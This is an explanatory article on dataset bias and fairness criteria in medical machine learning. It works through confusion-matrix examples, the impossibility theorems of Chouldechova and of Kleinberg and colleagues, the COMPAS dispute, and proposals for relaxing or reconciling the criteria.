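# Why no single fairness metric or mitigation method handles every mechanism of dataset bias

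## What are dataset bias, fairness metrics and mitigation methods?

Medical machine learning trains models on records of past patients, such as scans and diagnoses, to predict the condition of new ones. Those records can misrepresent some groups of patients, a distortion researchers call dataset bias, and a model that fits them closely will repeat it. Researchers use fairness metrics to compare a model's results across groups, and mitigation methods to make the results fairer by changing the data, the training or the outputs. In *No Fair Lunch*, an analysis of bias in medical imaging, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) argue that no metric or mitigation method can succeed against every mechanism of dataset bias. Hospitals may record disease at distorted rates in some groups, the disease may look different from group to group, or annotators may label it by different standards. A remedy for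 one of these can be useless or harmful against another. They argue that this limit holds in principle, so better engineering would not remove it.

### A classifier that flags disease

Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, flags a lung disease from chest scans. X is the scan, and Z is the patient's true condition, 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. Nobody observes Z directly, so the developers train on Y, the label in the record, which may come from a biopsy, a radiologist's reading or a program that extracts diagnoses from written reports. A is the sensitive attribute, the group membership at issue, such as sex, age band or self-reported race, coded here as 0 or 1. The classifier computes a risk score R from the scan and flags the patient (Ŷ = 1) if R exceeds a threshold t.

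The recorded label Y can differ from the true condition Z. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. The records held no diagnosis of circulatory failure, so the developers used a stand-in that clinicians had approved: arterial lactate above 2 mmol/L and mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. But neurological patients receive drugs that keep their blood pressure high, so the stand-in may be wrong for them. If so, a model that predicted Y perfectly would still be wrong about some of these patients.

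Now suppose the classifier has processed the scans of 1,000 patients from group A = 0, and compare its flags with the labels. The result is a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged (Ŷ = 1) | Not flagged (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill (Y = 1) | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Healthy (Y = 0) | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The base rate, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of the group that has the disease (200 of 1,000, or 20%). The true positive rate is the share of ill patients that the classifier flags (160 of 200, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients that it flags (80 of 800, or 10%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill (160 of 240, or 67%).

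"Ill" and "healthy" here refer to the label Y. If 30 of those 80 false alarms were people who had the disease but were labeled healthy, the classifier was right about them, but they still appear as errors in the matrix.

### The group fairness criteria

A second group, A = 1, also has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. The classifier flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones.

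| Rate | Group 0 | Group 1 | Criterion that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 24% | 17% | Demographic parity |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | Equal opportunity; equalized odds |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | Equalized odds |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% | Predictive parity |

Demographic parity, also called independence, requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where P stands for probability and the bar means "given". Patients in both groups must be equally likely to be flagged, but the flags need not be correct. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections from earlier work. First, a lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. Second, even a perfect predictor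 violates the criterion when base rates differ. In the example, a classifier that flagged exactly the ill patients would flag 20% of one group and 10% of the other.

Hardt and his coauthors proposed equalized odds instead, also called separation: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for both y = 1 and y = 0. Equal opportunity is the weaker version that requires this only for y = 1, so an ill patient has the same chance of being flagged in either group. Equalized odds also requires that a healthy patient have the same chance of a false alarm in either group. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes the harm from each error in diabetes prediction. A patient whose case is missed goes without preventive care. A false alarm wastes resources, and enough of them produce "alert fatigue", where clinicians start to ignore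 real warnings.

Which error is worse depends on what a positive prediction means. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examines models likely to be used for screening or triage. In one task, a positive prediction means "No Finding", so a false positive is a missed diagnosis. The study therefore compared groups by false positive rate for that task and by false negative rate (the share of ill patients a model misses) for the diseases.

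*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines predictive parity as requiring that people who receive a positive decision be equally likely to have a positive outcome in both groups: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1). This criterion bears on how worried a flagged patient should be. In the example, a flagged patient has a 67% chance of disease in group 0 and a 47% chance in group 1.

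Calibration applies to the score, before any threshold. It requires P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and every group a. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 20%, 20 should turn out to have the disease, whichever group they belong to. Sufficiency is weaker and requires only that a given score correspond to the same actual risk in each group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1). If a score of 0.2 corresponds to an actual risk of 30% in both groups, that score satisfies sufficiency but fails calibration. When a model underestimates risk in only one group, using the same threshold for both groups will under-treat that group.

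Treatment can make calibration hard to check in a working hospital. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, point out that a high score may lead doctors to treat the patient. If the treatment works, fewer high-scoring patients have the bad outcome, and a well-calibrated model appears to overestimate their risk. Neher and Wolfson therefore compare scores with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment.

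The example classifier satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity. When base rates differ between groups, no classifier that flags anyone can satisfy all three.

*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found group criteria in 93.1% of 467 papers and individual fairness, which in its usual form requires similar results for similar patients, in only 4.3%. Computing any of the group criteria above requires only Y, A and the prediction or score, which limits what they can reveal about dataset bias. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious". Labels from biopsies and labels from a careless program could produce the same confusion matrix, and the criteria would then have the same values.

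### Dataset bias and algorithmic bias

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) separates dataset bias from algorithmic bias by considering a perfect model, one that makes no errors on its training data or on new data of exactly the same kind. Dataset bias is any distortion that this perfect model would still reproduce. Algorithmic bias is the error that a real, imperfect model or its training adds.

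Jones and colleagues make the idea exact by splitting the scan into two parts. X_Z is the part that the disease causes, such as visible damage to the lung. X_A is the part that carries information about group membership, which might be skin pigmentation in a photograph or the artifacts of one hospital's scanner. Leaving aside how patients entered the dataset, it is free of bias if

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

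The equation means that once the signs of disease are known, the traces of group membership add nothing to the prediction of the label Y. A badly trained model can still do worse on one group with such data, which would be algorithmic bias. If the equation does not hold, the traces help to predict Y, and the best model for that dataset will use them. Using them is sometimes right. For example, age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, and a model should take it into account.

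Other writers draw the line between dataset bias and algorithmic bias differently. A well-known American algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients because it predicted healthcare costs as a proxy for illness. Ahmed (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, attributes the error to the choice of prediction target rather than the learning method, while Chakradeo and colleagues classify the same case as algorithmic bias. It is dataset bias by the perfect-model test, because a model that predicted costs perfectly would have made the same error.

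The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n patients, ERM looks for the model f that makes the average error on the training data as small as possible:

minimize (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction. Because the average runs over patients, a group that makes up a tenth of the data contributes a tenth of the terms, and poor results for that group barely move the total. And because yᵢ is the recorded label, ERM copies whatever standard produced it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ERM approaches the Bayes-optimal model, the best possible predictor of Y from X. That would eliminate algorithmic bias and leave dataset bias fully in place. Jones and his coauthors consider the perfect model relevant to practice because deep networks often reach near-zero error on their training data, though that is no guarantee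 of low error on new patients.

### Where mitigation acts

Mitigation methods intervene before, during or after training.

Reweighing works on the data. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of medication for opioid addiction, describes it as giving each training example a weight that depends on its group and label. The usual weight is P(A = a) P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y), which is the number of such patients expected if group and disease were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In the running example, 300 of 2,000 patients are ill and the groups are the same size, so the expected number is 150 ill patients in each. The 200 in group 0 therefore get a weight of 0.75 and the 100 in group 1 a weight of 1.5. With matching weights for the healthy patients (about 1.06 and 0.94), both groups end up with a base rate of 15%. If the disease really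 is twice as common in group 0, the model is trained on incorrect base rates.

Adversarial training changes the learning process. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, a systematic review, diagrams a network with three parts. A feature extractor condenses the scan into a list of numbers (the features), a target branch predicts the disease from them, and a sensitive branch predicts the patient's group from them. Training adjusts the extractor so that the target branch's error falls while the sensitive branch's error rises. If this works, the features no longer reveal the patient's group. This is one form of fair representation learning, which removes information about A from a model's features.

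Group-specific thresholds change a model's outputs without changing the model itself. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 catches 80% of ill patients in one group and 60% in the other. Lowering the second group's threshold until it also catches 80% achieves equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues show that equalized odds may require randomized thresholds. Either way, the hospital has to know each patient's group when it makes a decision.

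*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) compares mitigation methods that change the data, the training or the outputs. Changes to the data work with almost any model but can destroy genuine predictive patterns. Changes to training typically give the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but each method suits only certain model designs. Changes to outputs are attractive for systems already in use because they require no retraining, but they often harm the model's quality. Of the 467 papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 200 identified bias without offering a way to mitigate it.

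### How to read a causal diagram

A causal diagram represents assumptions about how the data were generated. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from Z to X means that forcing Z to a different value would change the likelihood of X, with all else held constant. Leaving out an arrow is also a strong assumption, because it means there is no direct effect. In the running example, the disease affects both the scan (Z → X) and the diagnosis (Z → Y), and group membership also affects the scan (A → X).

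The causal direction between a scan and its label can be less obvious. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, but a radiologist's visual reading might change, in which case the arrow runs from the image (X) to the label (Y).

In a causal diagram, associations can follow paths of arrows in either direction. Castro and his coauthors explain the basic patterns with skin cancer. Sunlight damages skin cells, and the damage leads to cancer. The damage is a mediator, and once it is known, sun exposure adds nothing to the prediction of cancer. Sunlight also raises vitamin D, so vitamin D levels and skin damage are associated although neither causes the other. Sunlight is a confounder of this association, which disappears when we compare only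 people with equal exposure.

A collider, a common effect of two causes, behaves in the opposite way. Sunlight and genetic predisposition both lead to skin damage, and they are unrelated in the general population. But among people with damaged skin, those who rarely go outdoors are more likely to have the predisposition, because sunlight is less likely to explain their damage. Restricting attention to one value of a variable is called conditioning on it, and conditioning on a collider can create an association between two unrelated causes.

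Every dataset involves conditioning of this kind because it includes some patients and leaves out others. A diagram shows this with a selection node S, which is 1 for patients in the dataset and 0 for all others. In the skin-lesion example, doctors refer patients for biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels does not represent pigmented lesions in general.

Selection can also create a link between group and disease. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people are ill in both groups. Everyone in group 0 lives near the clinic and gets a scan. In group 1, all 100 ill people come to the clinic for a scan, but only 300 of the 900 healthy people do. Group and illness both affect selection (A → S ← Z), which makes S a collider. The resulting dataset has a base rate of 10% in group 0 and 25% in group 1, and a model trained on it can learn to treat traces of group 1 in a scan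 as evidence of illness. The same two percentages would appear if the disease really were more common in group 1 (A → Z), so choosing the right causal diagram requires knowing how the patients came to the clinic.

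## Why can common fairness criteria not all hold at once?

The classifier in the running example has the same true positive rate (80%) and false positive rate (10%) in both groups. Yet a flagged patient has a 67% chance of disease in group 0 and a 47% chance in group 1. Developers could make those two chances equal, but the error rates would then almost always differ between the groups. This conflict follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any way of flagging patients, including a doctor's judgment.

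### How the base rate constrains the error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links the base rate, the positive predictive value and the error rates in a single equation, which follows from the confusion matrix. Take a group of N patients with base rate p, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for the true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value. The group has pN ill patients and (1 − p)N healthy ones, so the numbers of true positives (TP) and false positives (FP) are

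TP = p × N × TPR

FP = (1 − p) × N × FPR.

PPV is the share of flags that are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every correct flag. With a PPV of 0.5, for example, there is one false alarm per correct flag. Setting FP/TP equal to this ratio and solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of disease, the number of ill patients per healthy one. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, only this factor can differ between them, and the false positive rates must differ in proportion. Base rates of 20% and 10% give odds of 1/4 and 1/9. Suppose the developers want a TPR of 80% and a PPV of 50% in both groups:

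| Per 1,000 patients | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 100 |
| Healthy | 800 | 900 |
| Ill and flagged (TPR 80%) | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy and flagged (PPV 50%) | 160 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 160/800 = 20% | 80/900 = 8.9% |

A healthy patient in group 0 is now more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy patient in group 1.

Chouldechova points out that developers can choose which of the three rates to leave unequal, but some choices make the classifier miss many more ill patients. For example, to lower group 0's false positive rate to 8.9% while keeping its PPV at 50%, the classifier could raise only 71 false alarms and correctly flag only 71 patients. It would then miss 129 of the 200 ill patients instead of 40. Chouldechova suggests that letting the PPV differ may be better in some cases.

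The identity allows PPV, false positive rate and true positive rate to match across groups with different base rates if the classifier never flags a healthy patient. Its PPV is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so the true positive rates can match too. Few medical tests are that good, and a negative result would still mean different things in the two groups. With a TPR of 80% in both groups, 40 of the 840 unflagged patients in group 0 would be ill (4.8%), compared with 20 of 920 in group 1 (2.2%).

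### The impossibility theorem for risk scores

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, so a separate theorem is needed for scores. Suppose every flagged patient has a score of 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. If the scores are calibrated, the PPV is 90% in the first group and 60% in the second.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, supplied it. They consider any rule that sorts people into bins according to their features, possibly with some randomness, and gives everyone in a bin the same score between 0 and 1. They define three conditions:

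- Calibration within groups, as defined earlier.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the condition have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the condition have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are a weaker form of equalized odds for scores. They require groups to have the same average score among the ill and the same average score among the healthy, while full separation requires the whole distribution of scores to match in both cases.

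By the theorem, a rule can satisfy all three fairness conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Perfect prediction means that, for any set of features, either everyone with those features has the condition being predicted or nobody does.

A proof needs only averages, as Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, show. Let x be the average score of healthy people and y the average score of ill people. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. By calibration, the share of ill people in each bin equals the bin's score, so the average score over a whole group equals its base rate p:

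(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

Assume that each group has both ill and healthy members. If y = 1, the equation gives x = 0. Every ill person then has a score of 1 and every healthy person a score of 0, and because scores depend only on features, the features must determine who is ill. That is perfect prediction. If y is less than 1, we can divide:

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

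The left side is the same in both groups, so the odds of disease are too, and the base rates are equal.

Suppose 20% of patients in group 0 and 10% in group 1 are ill, and ill patients average a score of 0.6 in both groups. Calibration then requires healthy patients to average 0.10 in group 0 and 0.044 in group 1, which violates balance for the negative class.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, but do not ensure it. The simplest score that satisfies them assigns every patient the base rate, which is useless for diagnosis. Perfect prediction would require scans that never leave the diagnosis in doubt. Including group membership as a feature does not help either, because the theorem still holds in that case.

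Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if the data come close to one of the exceptions. Work on relaxed criteria, such as Benger and Ligett's *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines how closely a score can satisfy the conditions together.

### Conflicts between pairs of criteria

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives short proofs that any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ, so dropping one of the three criteria does not resolve the conflict.

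Demographic parity and calibration cannot both hold when the groups have different base rates. A calibrated score averages to the base rate in each group, which is 0.20 in group 0 and 0.10 in group 1. Demographic parity for scores requires the same distribution in both groups, and therefore the same average, so even a perfect score violates it.

Demographic parity and equalized odds can hold together only for a useless classifier. The share of a group that the classifier flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves

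(p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR),

where p₀ and p₁ are the two base rates. In the running example this is 0.10 × 0.70, or 7 percentage points, which is exactly the gap between the 24% and 17% of patients flagged. The gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, and then the classifier flags ill and healthy patients equally often, as a coin toss would. The size of the conflict depends on the base rates. If they were 20% and 19%, the same classifier would miss demographic parity by only 0.7 points.

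The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues implies that equalized odds and calibration conflict, because a score that satisfies separation also satisfies both balance conditions. Weakening calibration to sufficiency changes little. If a score satisfies sufficiency, we can replace each of its values with the actual risk it corresponds to. The new score is calibrated and still satisfies separation, so it must be perfect.

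Matsui Smola and Smola also prove more broadly that whenever the two groups' data differ, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate some other criterion, even if the base rates are equal. However, their definition of a criterion covers comparisons of almost any function of the patients' features, so a difference in age between the groups could count as a violation, though few clinicians would call that unfair. The result is better read as a reason not to assume that a model is fair because it meets every criterion on a list than as proof that every model is unfair.

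### The testing debates of the 1960s and 1970s

Researchers first ran into these conflicts in educational and employment testing. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether admissions and hiring tests discriminated by race.

T. Anne Cleary of Educational Testing Service proposed an early definition of test bias. Under her definition, a test is biased if a single line, fitted to predict everyone's later performance from their test scores, consistently predicts too high or too low for members of one group. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three schools and found little evidence of bias. Critics objected that her definition ignored the unequal false positive and false negative rates that arise when base rates differ. One of them, Robert Thorndike, proposed instead that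 the number of people a test selects, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group.

In 1971 Richard Darlington put these ideas into a common form by asking what correlation each definition of fairness requires between test score and group membership. Suppose later success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the test score. Cleary's definition then requires a correlation of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third definition, under which group has no effect on the score once success is known, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Demographic parity requires zero. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or success is unrelated to group. These two cases closely correspond to the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found 45 years later.

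Other criteria now common in machine learning soon followed. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, and Robert Linn described equal positive predictive values without endorsing them. In 1976, Petersen and Novick considered what is now called equalized odds. Research on such definitions then largely stopped, which Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute to the lack of any clear basis for preferring one definition to another. Several participants in the debate had concluded that the choice depended on social values and could not be settled by statistics.

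### The COMPAS dispute

The argument returned in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested for a new offense within two years. It counted any score above 4 as "higher risk". The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give these rates:

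| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest) | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because Black defendants with no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to be labeled higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the label meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the last row shows. The company's statement, Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, also alleges technical errors and rejects the finding of racial bias. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) also defended the tool on the basis of calibration in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

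Part of the dispute was about which scores should count as higher risk. Northpointe objected that combining medium and high scores inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replies that the racial disparity was starker at the company's preferred cutoffs. However, no cutoff could have satisfied both sides. Chouldechova showed that at any cutoff where COMPAS achieves predictive parity, the difference in base rates guarantees some imbalance in its error rates.

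The identity also shows how large that imbalance can be. Suppose COMPAS had a PPV of 60% and a true positive rate of 60% for both groups. With Broward County's base rates, the false positive rates would still be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. Chouldechova calculated that, to equalize the false positive rates with the PPV held at the White defendants' 59%, the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to about 70%.

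The gap can still cause harm even though it is mathematically unavoidable. If courts punish higher-risk defendants more severely, Black defendants who would not reoffend receive harsher sentences on average than White defendants who would not. Chouldechova found that the gap in labels shrinks but does not disappear after adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the severity of the charge. Black defendants with no new arrest still had 1.72 times the odds of a high-risk score compared with similar White defendants. In its reply to the company, ProPublica quoted the view that the score might be unbiased from a sentencer's perspective and biased from a defendant's. A judge cares about calibration because it determines what a score means, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labeled high-risk.

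### True labels and unexplained base rates

In all these proofs, p is the base rate of the recorded label Y. Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about how the labels, features and group memberships arose, which makes their theorem more general. But the theorem does not distinguish a real difference between groups from an error in the records.

In the COMPAS case, the courts care about new offenses, but the data record new arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people with no recorded new arrest (Y = 0) probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from the other, this distorts the base rates of 51% and 39%, as well as the error rates and predictive values that both sides cited.

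Some fairness criteria depend on the labels more than others. Demographic parity needs no labels, but *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that equalized odds requires reliable ground truth, which is not always available. Zehlike and colleagues add that without at least approximate ground truth, there is generally no way to evaluate a model's performance.

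In medicine too, a gap between two groups' recorded base rates may be real, or it may come from missed diagnoses or from how patients entered the dataset. The identity gives the same false positive rates whatever the cause. If the disease is equally common in both groups, correcting the records would make the base rates equal and the criteria would no longer have to conflict, but if the disease is rarer in one group, the conflict would remain.

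## Can the conflict between criteria be avoided?

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality between groups and apply every criterion to the same output. The conflict matters only if fairness requires all of the criteria. Researchers have challenged all three assumptions. A developer might also hope that a long enough list of criteria would settle whether a model is fair.

### Accepting approximate equality

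In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue that practitioners often accept gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points between groups on measures such as the true positive rate. They study how far such tolerances make it possible to satisfy several fairness criteria at once.

In the running example, suppose a hospital accepts gaps of up to 5 percentage points in the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the positive predictive value (PPV). If developers could cut the false positive rate in group 1 from 10% to 5% and leave everything else unchanged, the PPV would be 67% in group 0 and 64% in group 1. All three gaps would then be within this limit, but a healthy patient in group 0 would be twice as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy patient in group 1.

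Bell and colleagues used a solver, a program that searches for all solutions to a set of conditions, to count the combinations of error rates and PPV that meet the criteria. The search moved in steps of one percentage point and covered base rates from 1% to 99%. With no tolerance, it found 3,640 solutions, all where the two base rates were equal. With a tolerance of 10 points, it found 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were still many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

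The conflict is easier to avoid when base rates are near 50%. Base rates of 40% and 50% allowed more solutions than 10% and 20%, although both pairs differ by 10 points. This may be because Chouldechova's identity depends on the odds of disease, which differ by a factor of 1.5 between 40% and 50% and by a factor of 2.25 between 10% and 20%. Higher accuracy also helps. With a tolerance of 5 points, the solver found 7,554 solutions with a PPV below 25% and 10,007 with a PPV of 75% or more.

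If the third criterion is overall accuracy instead of PPV, there is a simple formula. For a tolerance γ and a base rate gap g, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can pass is

4γ/g − 4γ²/g²,

as long as γ is no more than half of g. A tolerance of 5 points and a base rate gap of 20 points give 75%. Accuracy is easy to match, however, because it lumps missed patients together with false alarms.

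Bell and colleagues then used five real datasets, which gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute. For each combination, they searched for lists of people to flag that met all three conditions, measuring list size as a share of the dataset. This time they required the ratio of the rates to be between 0.8 and 1.2. A 5-point tolerance would have accepted false positive rates of 0.2% and 4%, which differ by a factor of 20. They also capped the PPV at 70% to imitate an imperfect classifier. A suitable list existed at one or more sizes in 29 of the 32 cases, and at every size in 15.

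| Outcome | Groups | Base rates | List sizes that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Taiwan | Women, men | 21%, 24% | All |
| Mathematics test, Ukraine | Urban, rural | 28%, 40% | 5–90% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Men, women | 45%, 90% | 5–10% |
| German test, Ukraine | Urban, rural | 9%, 27% | None |

The search behind these results selected patients using their true outcomes, so it proves that a suitable list exists, but not that a model could find it from the patients' features. Bell and colleagues name this as the next problem to solve.

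The test is also easy to pass when the list is short. In the diabetes data, 62% of patients are ill. If a list flags 10% of patients and at most 70% of them are ill, it includes at most 11% of the ill patients. The list then misses close to 90% of ill patients overall, so the ratio of miss rates between groups can stay within bounds even if it includes twice the share of ill patients in one group as in the other.

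Dividing people into finer groups makes approximate equality harder to reach. When Bell and colleagues predicted income, base rates differed by up to 20 percentage points between racial groups, and lists that achieved approximate equality could include up to half of the dataset. When they split the groups by both race and sex, the largest gap in base rates grew to 30 points, and the lists could include at most 35% of the dataset.

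Small gaps are therefore a reasonable goal when base rates are similar and the model is accurate. For rare diseases, whether a hospital measures the gap as a difference or a ratio matters a great deal. If a disease affects 1% of one group and 2% of another, the base rates are only one point apart, and a tolerance in percentage points is easy to meet. But with equal PPVs and true positive rates, the second group would have about twice the false positive rate of the first.

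### Different criteria for the score and the decision

A hospital could instead require the risk score to be calibrated and the decision to satisfy equalized odds. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) shows that this is often possible, even with the same cutoff for both groups, because the theorems only rule out meeting both criteria with a single output.

The example classifier, which satisfies equalized odds, shows how it works. Give every flagged patient a score equal to the actual risk among flagged patients in the same group, and do the same for unflagged patients:

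| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of flagged patients | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Score of unflagged patients | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Average score of ill patients | 0.54 | 0.38 |

These scores are calibrated by construction. A doctor who treats everyone with a score above 0.3 will treat exactly the patients the classifier flagged, so the decisions still satisfy equalized odds.

The method works only if the cutoff falls between the scores of flagged and unflagged patients in both groups. With a cutoff of 0.5, the doctor would treat nobody in group 1. A slightly more accurate classifier would solve this. If the false positive rate fell to 8.9% in both groups, the PPV in group 1 would reach 50%. Reich and Vijaykumar conclude that better data make the two criteria easier to combine, and that removing informative features makes them harder to combine.

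The inequality now appears in the average scores of ill patients, which are higher in group 0 than in group 1. The score therefore violates balance for the positive class, as the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues requires. The PPVs are still 67% and 47%, so a doctor who sees only the flag and doesn't know the patient's group will still misjudge how likely the patient is to be ill.

The two-valued score above also hides any differences in risk among flagged patients. Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm searches for the most accurate score that meets both requirements, but it has to randomize some scores, so two patients with identical records can receive different ones. It also requires each patient's group as an input, and it equalizes error rates only at a cutoff chosen in advance. An extension equalizes them over a range of cutoffs, but its scores are less accurate and a solution exists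 in fewer cases.

Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to the COMPAS scores from Broward County and removed the gap in error rates at a cutoff of 0.54 while keeping the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender who approves people likely to pay their bills, and required only equal true positive rates. Before this requirement, the lender approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1% of those with less. The requirement brought both rates to 72.7% and raised the lender's losses by about 3%. In diagnosis, lowering one group's true positive rate in this way would mean missing some ill patients whom the model could have found.

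Other proposals weaken the criteria themselves. Zehlike and colleagues report an earlier proof that calibration is compatible with a relaxed version of only one error rate condition at a time, and that satisfying the two together amounts to randomizing some predictions. Their own method blends three versions of the score, each designed to satisfy one criterion, using weights the decision-maker chooses. The blended score generally satisfies none of the three criteria in full. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker form of calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equalized odds even in nontrivial cases.

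### Does fairness require every criterion?

If some of the criteria have nothing to do with fairness, violating them is no loss. The philosopher Robert Long (2020) takes this view of equal false positive rates. In *Fairness in machine learning*, he imagines a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct in both sections.

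| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given by mistake | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers given a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2 whose paper deserved an A, gets a B. He complains that students who deserved an A in his section were four times as likely to suffer this mistake as those in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. Long argues that if a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair.

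Long then supposes that the teacher grades section 1 a little more harshly and gives 12 Bs, 3 of them by mistake. Section 1 still has the lower false positive rate (15% versus 40%), but Filbert is now better off in section 2.

He also objects to what equal false positive rates would require. The teacher would have to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1, only because more papers in section 2 deserve a B. Similarly, a city that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest would have to set a higher risk threshold for Black defendants, turning some of them away while paying White defendants with the same risk.

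In Long's view, fairness depends on decision thresholds, which should reflect how much each kind of error harms the people affected. If errors are worse for one group, that group may deserve a different threshold, whatever its base rate. If the harms are the same, fairness requires a common threshold and calibrated scores, because a score that exaggerates one group's risk has the same effect as a stricter threshold for that group. False positive rates can still matter indirectly. For example, detaining a large share of a community's harmless members may damage the whole community, and a gap in false positive rates between groups can indicate that scores are miscalibrated.

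The argument about Filbert depends on the teacher giving a paper the same grade in either section. A medical classifier may not meet this condition. If it picks up traces of group membership in a scan, two patients with the same signs of disease can receive different scores, and one of them has a reason to prefer being in the other group. Long's example also assumes that the correct grades are known. The COMPAS data record arrests, and Long himself notes that the scores are therefore probably miscalibrated as a measure of reoffending.

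In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden (2021) lists eleven statistical criteria, including equal error rates, equal predictive values and demographic parity. He argues that a plainly fair algorithm, which makes the best possible predictions, can violate all of them except calibration, even when base rates are equal.

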